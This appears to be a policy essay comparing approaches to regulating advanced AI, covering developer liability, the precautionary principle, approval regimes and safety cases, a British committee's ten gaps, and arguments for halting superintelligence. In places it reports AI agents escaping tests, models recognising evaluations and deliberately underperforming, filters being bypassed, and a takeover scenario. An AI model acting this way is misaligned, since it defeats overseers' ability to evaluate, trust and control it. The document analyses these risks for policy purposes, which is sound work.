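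Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents otherwise support their view. They think known security methods would have stopped the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and they point out that people noticed the agents while the agents were still clumsy and far from causing serious harm. That is some evidence that people will notice problems early, though investigators can study only the agents they have caught. Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies held legally liable for their agents, more money spent on methods of control, and standards set for how AI companies run themselves.

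### Ball's case against both licensing and laissez-faire

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes a narrower position. He wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. He argues that the deregulation that helped the American internet industry is unlikely to work for AI. He also opposes nationalisation, which could cut developers off from foreign researchers and private money.

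He opposes a licensing body like the US drug regulator because he thinks AI's risks are too varied for one agency, and that AI companies and their opponents would both put political pressure on it. He would instead fund government tests for threats to national security, build a network of private organisations like METR to check developers' safety claims, and require companies to be open about the most serious dangers.

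The worry about political pressure is reasonable, but the objection about scope is easier to answer. Ball's list of the most serious dangers is short: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that act alone for long periods, "and the like". A government could limit licensing to those dangers. His private inspectors, like METR now, could not stop a release themselves.

### Observations that would count against this view

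Narayanan and Kapoor have made some predictions that people can check, and others follow from their argument. The following would count against them:

- An AI agent does serious damage during development or testing before anyone notices it.
- Organisations quickly hand important decisions to AI without a long period of trials. Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch.
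- Attackers keep their advantage even after hospitals and power companies have equally good AI tools and the money to use them.
- AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2025 essay predicts neither. It does not accept gifts to charity as a good test of persuasion, because people often give willingly.
- AI companies fail to improve their precautions after the public anger of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe this as a test of their approach.

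## The view that developers should prove safety before they proceed

Narayanan and Kapoor would let most AI systems go ahead until somebody finds a problem. Others want developers to show that a powerful system is safe enough before they train it further, use it or sell it. If the evidence left serious doubt, the developer would have to wait.

American drug regulators took this approach with thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe when a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, did not know that the drug harmed unborn children, but she thought the company's safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more until doctors abroad discovered the harm in late 1961. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American.

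### Why the burden might fall on the developer

One argument for the rule is that releasing a dangerous system could do far more harm than delaying a safe one. Suppose (with invented figures) that an AI system might do €10 trillion of damage, that a year of testing would show whether it will, and that waiting would cost society €50 billion in lost benefits. The wait is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, since 0.5% of €10 trillion is €50 billion. Officials who had to prove danger before acting would probably have to allow the system's release even if the chance were 20%.

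The developer also knows the system best and decides which tests to run. If missing evidence counts in a product's favour, as it often does with chemicals, a company can gain by not testing for harm. Delaying the sale until the evidence exists gives the company a reason to test. And most of the people a disaster would harm never agreed to the risk and would get little of the profit.

Some developers accept part of this view. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes an OpenAI blog post saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems, meaning systems smarter than people, without being able to control them. The Future of Life Institute wants the most advanced general-purpose systems to be licensed, with developers required to prove that a system is suitable for release.

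### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of proof of harm does not justify failing to protect against it. The rules differ considerably in what they require.

Governments adopted a weak form of this view in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. But the declaration doesn't specify who has to prove what, and a government that judged every measure too expensive could do nothing and still comply.

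In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners set out a strong form of this view in the Wingspread Statement. They said that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

The European Commission's communication of 2000 takes a position between the two. Under it, officials may act on reasonable grounds for concern when a scientific assessment cannot determine the size of the risk. But their measures should be proportionate, consistent with earlier decisions in similar cases, and open to review as evidence arrives. Officials should also consider the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and should not aim for zero risk. The Commission noted that lawmakers had already put the burden of proof on the makers of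 medicines, pesticides and food additives, and said that whether to do so for other products should be decided case by case.

Suppose early tests suggest that an AI model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers, but the results are inconclusive. The Rio wording would let a government order safeguards without waiting for certainty. The Commission's approach would also allow this, if officials weighed the cost against the danger and later reviewed the order. The Wingspread wording would bar the developer from releasing the model until it had resolved the doubt.

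### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that blocks nuclear power because of a possible accident may end up burning more coal, and the smoke also kills people. A regulator that holds back a drug until its safety is certain may let patients die. If possible harm is enough to rule out an action, it also rules out precautions that could cause harm. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers and overlook the others.

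An AI company could similarly argue that holding back a model will delay new medicines, or leave hospitals without a defence against hackers who have other models.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must be judged by the same test as the threat it addresses. A government first decides what sort of harm, with how much evidence, calls for action. It then checks whether the proposed precaution would itself threaten harm of that sort. If the test is "a plausible threat of killing a million people", a six-month delay to a coding model would probably be acceptable despite its drawbacks, but a ban on all medical software might itself pose such a threat.

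Another reply is that the law needs a default for cases of doubt, and delay is usually easier to reverse than release. A company that holds back a model can still release it next year, but it can't recall copies that other people already hold. That is a good reason to prefer delay, though delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whom the technology could have saved.

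Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule against anything that might do harm, but it is weaker against a rule limited to a few severe harms. He himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. The objection still applies if delay could also lead to a catastrophe, for instance by letting a less careful country build the system first. Supporters of the rule would then have to compare the two dangers, which requires some of the risk estimation they hoped to avoid.

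### How approval would work for AI

Under approval regulation, nobody may sell a product until its maker has done certain experiments and a government agency has accepted the results. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for regulating AI. It recommended that the most capable general-purpose models need approval before release, with the burden of proof on developers. It also wanted checks to continue throughout a model's life, regulators to examine the important evidence directly, and industry fees to help pay for the work.

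A full system for AI might have these stages:

| Stage | What the developer submits | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The abilities it expects, and its plans for security and containment | Allow, add conditions or postpone |
| During training and internal use | Test results, incidents and near misses | Pause the work |
| Before release to customers | A safety case and independent test results | Approve, restrict or refuse |
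| Before anyone can download the model | Evidence that it is safe without the company's own safeguards | Approve or refuse |
| After release | Incident reports and notice of important changes | Reassess or suspend |

The first stage resembles the permission a drug company needs before it gives a new drug to people. This stage has mattered more for AI since agents escaped from tests in 2026, because a regulator who reviewed only finished products would have acted too late.

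The fourth row concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The 2026 report *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It found no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

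Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who also worked on *Dark Speculation*, doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024) they give several reasons:

- It is hard to say what the product is. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools.
- Regulators may not know which harms to test for, let alone how likely they are.
- Harm can spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while a stolen or copied model may injure people who never used it.
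- Responsibility is divided among the companies that train a model, adapt it, host it and build products with it.

In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) report a related worry in the technology industry that AI never reaches a final version because companies keep updating it. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) add that a low-risk customer-service chatbot can become high-risk when somebody uses it for mental health advice. They still want developers of high-risk systems to document how they manage risk before they enter the market.

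Regulators could handle the updates by requiring a new review after any important change, although they would have to decide which changes count. Uncertainty about the harms is a more serious problem. A drug trial works because researchers know roughly what to measure, but an AI regulator could test for the wrong things and approve a dangerous model. The spread of harm may support requiring prior approval, since it makes a late response less useful. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject such a requirement outright, but expect regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests first.

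Requiring approval may also protect large companies from competition. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that the richest developers can most easily afford independent testing. Lawmakers could limit the rule to those developers, as OpenAI has suggested, though a small company might build something dangerous too. A narrower rule would also partly answer Ball's objection to licensing.

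### Building a safety case

British regulators began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case is a structured argument that an installation is safe. The operator has to make the argument, and inspectors then look for weaknesses in it.

Here is a short, invented one for an AI model that customers can use only through the company's website.

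1. Claim: the model will not enable people without expert training to break into a hospital's network.
2. Argument: the model is too weak at hacking to help them, and if it turned out to be stronger, the company's filters would stop it from answering.
3. Evidence on ability: 40 volunteers with the model got into a copy of a hospital network no more often than 40 without it.
4. Evidence on the filters: they blocked 93% of harmful requests.

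An inspector would need to ask how many times someone can try to get past the filters, because a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. If each attempt has a 7% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50% for ten attempts and 97% for 50. Similarly, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time in testing. The company could block an account after three refused requests and add that to its evidence, but the inspector would then ask how easily a blocked user can open another account.

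The case now depends more on the claim that the model is weak at hacking. But some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to a press release for the 2026 edition of the same report, carried by the news agency AAP. If this model did so, it might have deliberately given the volunteers poor help. The company can no longer rely on the experiment, even though the inspector hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, this doubt is enough to stop the release until the company finds better evidence.

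At present such a doubt has no legal effect in most places, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report illustrates.

Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company that has spent billions on a model will be under pressure to conclude that it is safe, so somebody outside the company needs to look for flaws in the safety case.

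In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. This would apply the test much earlier than approval for sale. A developer can't yet show how the finished model will behave, so its case would have to cover what new abilities might appear in the next stage of training and whether the company could contain them. OpenAI also asked for independent assessments and for rules on when development should slow or stop. TechRadar reports that OpenAI preferred democratically accountable standards to the present arrangement, where the leading companies largely set their own.

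### The British committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the most detailed recent proposal of this kind in Britain. Its inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

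The committee published its report on 18 November. It listed ten gaps and called for a bill in the next session of Parliament.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Ministers set limits, with technical advice |
| No legal power to examine models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| No independent check on safety claims | A regulator that can require one |
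| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | Power to pause high-risk work |
| No safety evidence required before release | Compulsory assessments that outsiders scrutinise |
| No compulsory incident reports | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| No power to halt a release | Power to delay, prohibit or suspend |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
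| Poor routes to compensation | Clear liability along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The new regulator would be separate from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The institute could then advise on what test results mean without also deciding whether a company may proceed.

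The committee also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, as one of five approaches that it thinks must work together. The others are targeted rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A general duty can cover dangers that the law doesn't list. British employers already have a duty of this type, to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. If prosecuted, an employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. But courts normally apply such a duty after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace evidence of safety before release.

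Irreversible release is the hardest gap for Britain to close alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights. A British regulator could bar British banks and hospitals from using such a model, but it could not stop a company in Shanghai from posting it online. The committee wants an international agreement but says Britain should act at home without waiting for one.

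The committee also argues that safeguards would help the economy, because people won't adopt AI that they don't trust. It calculates that AI could add as much as £38 billion a year to the country's output. Delay would postpone some of that gain, but the committee's pre-release rules are for high-risk systems, and firms could keep adopting the rest.

Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a similar conclusion in September. It complained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks.

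The government has moved part of the way towards the committees' position. In April the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 23 September Narayan (2026) had told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration.

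The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a formal response would be due in January 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer on 30 November in an exchange with Byrne, who published it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham set out four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Byrne said these echoed much of his committee's report.

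None of the four puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could presumably decline. He also wants an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to November 2027, and companies may release several generations of models before then.

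### If nobody can prove a system safe

A rule that requires developers to prove safety works only if proof is possible. It may not be possible for the most capable AI systems, in which case the rule would amount to a ban on them.

If an AI agent completed about 300,000 test tasks without a disaster, testers could be 95% confident that it causes one in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, by the same statistics used in drug trials. A computer can run that many tests, but the result means little if the agent can recognise a test.

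*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that its AI is safe, most of which get harder to make as AI improves. The simplest is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, but the developer can't argue this once the model becomes capable of it. The developer can argue that its controls would stop the model, but a more capable model may be better at getting around them. It can argue that the model is trustworthy, which requires knowing how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Or it can rely on the judgement of another AI system, but then it has to show that the other system is trustworthy.

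Supporters of the rule reply that it need not require certainty. An AI regulator could weigh benefits against harm, as the FDA does, and ask for a strong argument for safety with no known fatal flaw. They add that if a company can't produce even that for a system that might cause a catastrophe, the project should wait, as the rule intends.

That answer is reasonable, but it means that requiring approval is not always a moderate alternative to a ban. It would be for many systems, because developers can show that a model is too weak to do serious damage or that they can contain it. For the most capable ones, the rule would mean a halt of unknown length. The earlier calculation assumed that a year of testing would settle whether the system is safe. If ten years of testing did not settle it, society would still have lost €500 billion in benefits.

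Researchers may also need to build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. Regulators could allow this in small steps, as they do when a drug company tests a drug on a few dozen people before a few thousand. The developer would have to argue only that the next step is safe, which is roughly what OpenAI's proposal for training runs implies. This works if new abilities appear gradually enough for testers to notice them before they become dangerous.

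A regulator might also accept a weak safety case as proof, because it could come under strong pressure to do so after refusing every application for several years while other countries went ahead. Parliament could make this less likely by saying, before the first application arrives, what kinds of evidence would be enough. If experts can't name any such evidence for the most capable systems, members would know they were voting for a halt.

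## The view that some technologies should be refused or halted

Some people think nobody should build certain technologies, at least for now, and they give two very different reasons. Several scholars of technology and law argue that risk assessment favours adoption whatever the technology is. A group of AI researchers and writers make the narrower claim that the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so no assessment could justify trying to build one.

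The two camps share little else. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how different organisations imagine AI's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects advanced AI to replace people as the main source of new technology, probably with catastrophic results. DAIR, a research institute critical of the AI industry, treats technology as political and tied to a particular setting. Someone who shares DAIR's outlook could dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy and still want a city to refuse facial recognition.

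### Winner's case against debating risk

In his essay "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", published in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argues that critics of industry get stuck when they agree to debate risk. The title comes from a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets more stuck with every blow.

He starts from everyday speech, in which a hazard is something to remove. If there is a deep pit beside the path to a school, people fill it or fence it off. A risk is something people sometimes choose to take in the hope of a gain, as investors and gamblers do. So a resident who calls a factory's smoke a "risk" has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that the smoke comes with a benefit, that the resident shares in it, and that it should be weighed against the harm.

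Winner expects delay to follow. Scientists usually want no more than a 5% chance of being wrong before they report an effect, and if officials adopt that standard, a suspect chemical stays in use while the research continues. He cites a study of people living near Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. The geneticist who ran it concluded that the chemicals might be responsible for much of the apparent increase in damaged chromosomes, but urged caution because he had no comparison group. Economists then ask what a remedy would cost, and psychologists ask why people who drive cars are afraid of power stations. Aaron Wildavsky, the defender of trial and error, and the anthropologist Mary Douglas went further and attributed environmentalists' fears largely to their groups' need for solidarity.

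Winner compares the result to a poker game with the deck stacked against the newcomer, though not necessarily on purpose. He accepts that many risk analysts have good intentions. He advises campaigners to call pollution "pollution" and to treat injuries at work as a question of justice.

Formaldehyde fits his account, since people kept using it throughout EPA's long evaluation, but thalidomide doesn't, because the company had to show American regulators that the drug was safe. Who bears the burden of proof seems to matter more than whether people say "risk" or "hazard".

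The pit is also an easy example because everyone can see it. The refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer looked harmless until scientists studied them. Winner grants that "risk" was the right word for early research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combined genes from different organisms and could not rule out that a dangerous microbe would escape. Much of the argument about advanced AI is closer to the recombinant DNA case than to the pit.

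He worried more about what would follow the DNA debate. Officials who had learned to ask about escaped microbes might approve any later form of genetic engineering that carried no substantial, measurable risk, without ever discussing whether people should direct the evolution of their own species. He thought arguments about reactor safety had already crowded out other questions about nuclear power. A government could do the same with AI if it established that a system rarely makes mistakes but never asked whether citizens want a machine to make the decisions.

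### The habit of repairing technology

Kaminski's term for this tendency, "techno-correctionist", came from a debate about prisons. Eaglin (2021), in *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame*, discusses programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Legal scholars mostly ask whether such a program is fair and transparent, and how judges should use it. They assume that numbers can solve the problems of a criminal justice system that holds 2.3 million people, and pay less attention to how law helped create those problems.

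Kaminski extends Eaglin's criticism of legal scholarship to risk regulation, which she says is usually meant to fix a technology so that people can use it. She also makes two further criticisms.

One criticism is that assessors favour what they can count. A regulator can count the wrong doses an AI system prescribes, but has no obvious way to measure a loss of dignity or privacy. Totals can also hide who gets hurt. Risk analysts have often taken the average adult white man as their standard person, so a limit that protects him may not protect other people. Kaminski also cites a complaint that the US nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify them.

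The other charge is that experts can make policy while appearing to do science, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". American food regulators, for example, settled largely by judgement on a factor of 100 to convert the results of animal tests into limits for people. The draft of the EU's AI Act similarly required developers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds", and left much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. The unelected members of those bodies could end up deciding how much unfairness is acceptable.

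Both charges describe real habits, but assessors can correct some of them. They can publish their default assumptions, as the Red Book recommended, and describe harms they can't measure in words. Kaminski says risk regulation may fit AI well enough in many ways, and she does not want governments to abandon it. She adds that American regulation of medicines and nuclear reactors starts with a ban and lifts it only for products shown to be safe enough. Her criticism therefore applies mainly to the lighter kind of regulation that most AI laws have borrowed.

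Experts who assess their own field may also want the work to go ahead. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines physicists' arguments that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Kent objects to the attitude that every interesting experiment must take place and that risk analyses exist to justify them.

### Who sets the tolerance for risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a related complaint about researchers who study human extinction. They argue that the field's most influential approach, which they call "techno-utopian", relies on moral views that few people hold, including the belief that humanity ought to reach its full technological potential. On that belief, permanently refusing a powerful technology could itself count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people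 to decide which dangers matter and what to do about them.

Cremer and Kemp's proposal would make refusal possible but not guarantee it, since voters may want the technology. They also warn that drastic measures to prevent a catastrophe can themselves be dangerous. A worldwide ban on AI research could therefore be dangerous, as could the research itself.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, examine military uses of AI. Governments have not set risk thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have instead set their own risk tolerance, justifying it by a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks. Khlaaf and Myers West call the result "safety revisionism", the replacement of established safety engineering terms and methods with vague new ones.

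The safety standard for airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If a targeting system built on a language model made a fatal mistake once in 1,000 hours, its failure rate would be a million times higher than that standard, however well it scored against rival models.

Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical systems. That would rule out many uses today, but would allow systems that met the standard. They are therefore demanding stricter assessment more than rejecting assessment. Some people in the field they criticise partly agree with them. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, have a similar complaint about AI developers' new practices.

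### The argument that nobody should build superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take seriously the danger that Khlaaf and Myers West call speculative. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably read its aims from those numbers or set them by hand.
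2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks tends to produce one that pursues goals persistently.
3. Those goals will probably differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplies energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.
4. A superintelligence with other goals would have no particular reason to keep people alive. It might kill them to stop them building a rival, or simply use up what they need to live.
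5. People would lose the conflict. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can predict that it will win.
6. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. Their methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to correct a failure.

Because of the last step, a better safety case would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers test carefully but can't repair once it is far from Earth. A drug company can move from testing a few dozen patients to a few thousand because the early patients resemble the later ones. But on the MIRI view, developers can learn little from a weak AI's good behavior about how a powerful AI would behave when it could take control.

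Evidence from present systems supports some of the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, points out that models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to stop them. If companies can't solve these easier problems, it is hard to be confident that they will solve the harder one in time.

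But misbehaviour by today's models does not establish that a superintelligence would have aims fatal to people. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and some researchers expect this to bring the models' aims closer to human ones. The sixth step also assumes a fairly sharp boundary between systems too weak to take over and systems strong enough to do so. If AI gains abilities gradually and makes serious but survivable mistakes on the way, developers may get many chances to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the escapes of 2026 as mistakes of this kind. A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that those agents were caught because they were clumsy, and that later ones will hide better.

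Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their case does not depend on certainty. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely, with millions of times fewer deaths at stake. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

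A 10% risk of extinction is much easier to defend than near-certainty, but anyone who claims it has to weigh that risk against benefits such as cures for disease, which someone who says extinction is certain need not do. Opponents can then dispute the number, ask about the benefits and propose ways to reduce the danger. Langdon Winner warned critics of technology against entering this kind of debate about risk.

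### The October 2025 statement

The best-known public call for a halt came from the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named supporters as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

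The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. It doesn't say who would judge whether either condition had been met.

Signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners requested in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives both the statement's text and Russell's comment.

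As Russell reads it, the safety condition is close to the rule that developers must prove safety before they proceed. But a drug company has to satisfy one regulator about one drug, while the statement would stop every developer until scientists in general were convinced. The public could also refuse a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe, for example because it would leave people with nothing useful to do. The requirement for public approval addresses the question Winner and Kaminski accuse assessors of skipping.

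The evidence on what the public wants is weaker than the campaign suggests. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed on the basis of the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first, under rules.

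### Mirror life: an assessment that ended in refusal

Biologists have already recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA uses right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as drugs.

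In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had hoped to make a mirror cell. They warned that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could still find food, because some nutrients are the same in both forms. The scientists concluded that a mirror bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread too widely for anyone to remove it.

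They also considered building in a safety feature, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but decided that this was not enough because it might fail or somebody might deliberately remove it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for work with that aim, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was much smaller. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue.

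Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the recommendation, and UNESCO's bioethics committee proposed a precautionary global moratorium. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which research should be off limits. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce mirror-image drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued for clearly distinguishing mirror molecules from mirror organisms so that useful research can continue.

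This history counts against the strongest version of Winner's argument. The scientists analysed a danger in detail, gave the possible benefits some weight, and still recommended refusal. They did so without estimating the probability of catastrophe. They had identified a plausible mechanism for a very severe outcome, with no reliable way to reverse it, and the obvious experiment for settling the remaining doubts would have been to make the organism.

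Refusing mirror bacteria was much easier than refusing advanced AI would be, however.

| | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could build it | A few specialised laboratories, probably not for at least a decade | Several large companies, and perhaps governments |
| What the builders would gain | Mostly knowledge, since mirror-image drugs don't require a living cell | Possibly enormous profits and military power |
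| How the harm would happen | Known defences fail to recognise the organism | A longer chain of steps, several of them disputed |
| What people could still develop | Mirror-image molecules | Existing and specialised AI, with a blurred boundary |

The scientists who gave up work on mirror cells had other research to do, and no company had spent billions on the project. No laboratory has yet been offered a large sum to ignore the recommendation. The case is good evidence that experts can recommend refusal when they have little to lose, but much weaker evidence that an AI company would do the same.

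### Refusal also needs an assessment

A government that wants to refuse dangerous technologies has to find out which ones are dangerous. For example, researchers had to study immune receptors to learn that a mirror bacterium was more dangerous than a mirror protein. A rule against anything that somebody fears would be open to Sunstein's objection that every option, including refusal, may do harm.

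Supporters of refusal can reply that they need less than a full risk assessment. In the Red Book's terms, they might identify the hazard and judge how severe it could be, without estimating its probability. This works reasonably well for mirror life, but for AI it leaves the problem of defining superintelligence. Hardin describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Scher and colleagues define it as substantially smarter than humans at all of them. A system might meet one definition but not the other, and its developer might not know which it met until training was finished.

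Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of calculations used to train a model, which inspectors can measure. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as many calculations. They set it low as a precaution because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Kaminski's question about policy disguised as technique applies here too, although Scher and colleagues are open about choosing caution.

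### Checking a ban

If only careful developers obeyed a ban, careless ones could be left to develop the technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that covers nearly every country.

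Inspectors would look mainly for computer chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. The treaty would require a monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

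Counting chips would stop working if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. According to the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level where monitoring starts. Eventually a home computer might be enough. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, and governments would have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

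The proposal is most vulnerable here because a state could hide a research group more easily than a data centre, and the powers needed to find one could help an authoritarian government watch its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, but think that a private company or a government in sole control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust. Other campaigners ask developers only to slow down.

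### The benefits a halt would give up

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They expect the halt to last as long as it takes to solve the problem of control, possibly decades. They acknowledge that society would lose useful abilities and that the halt would harm industry and financial markets.

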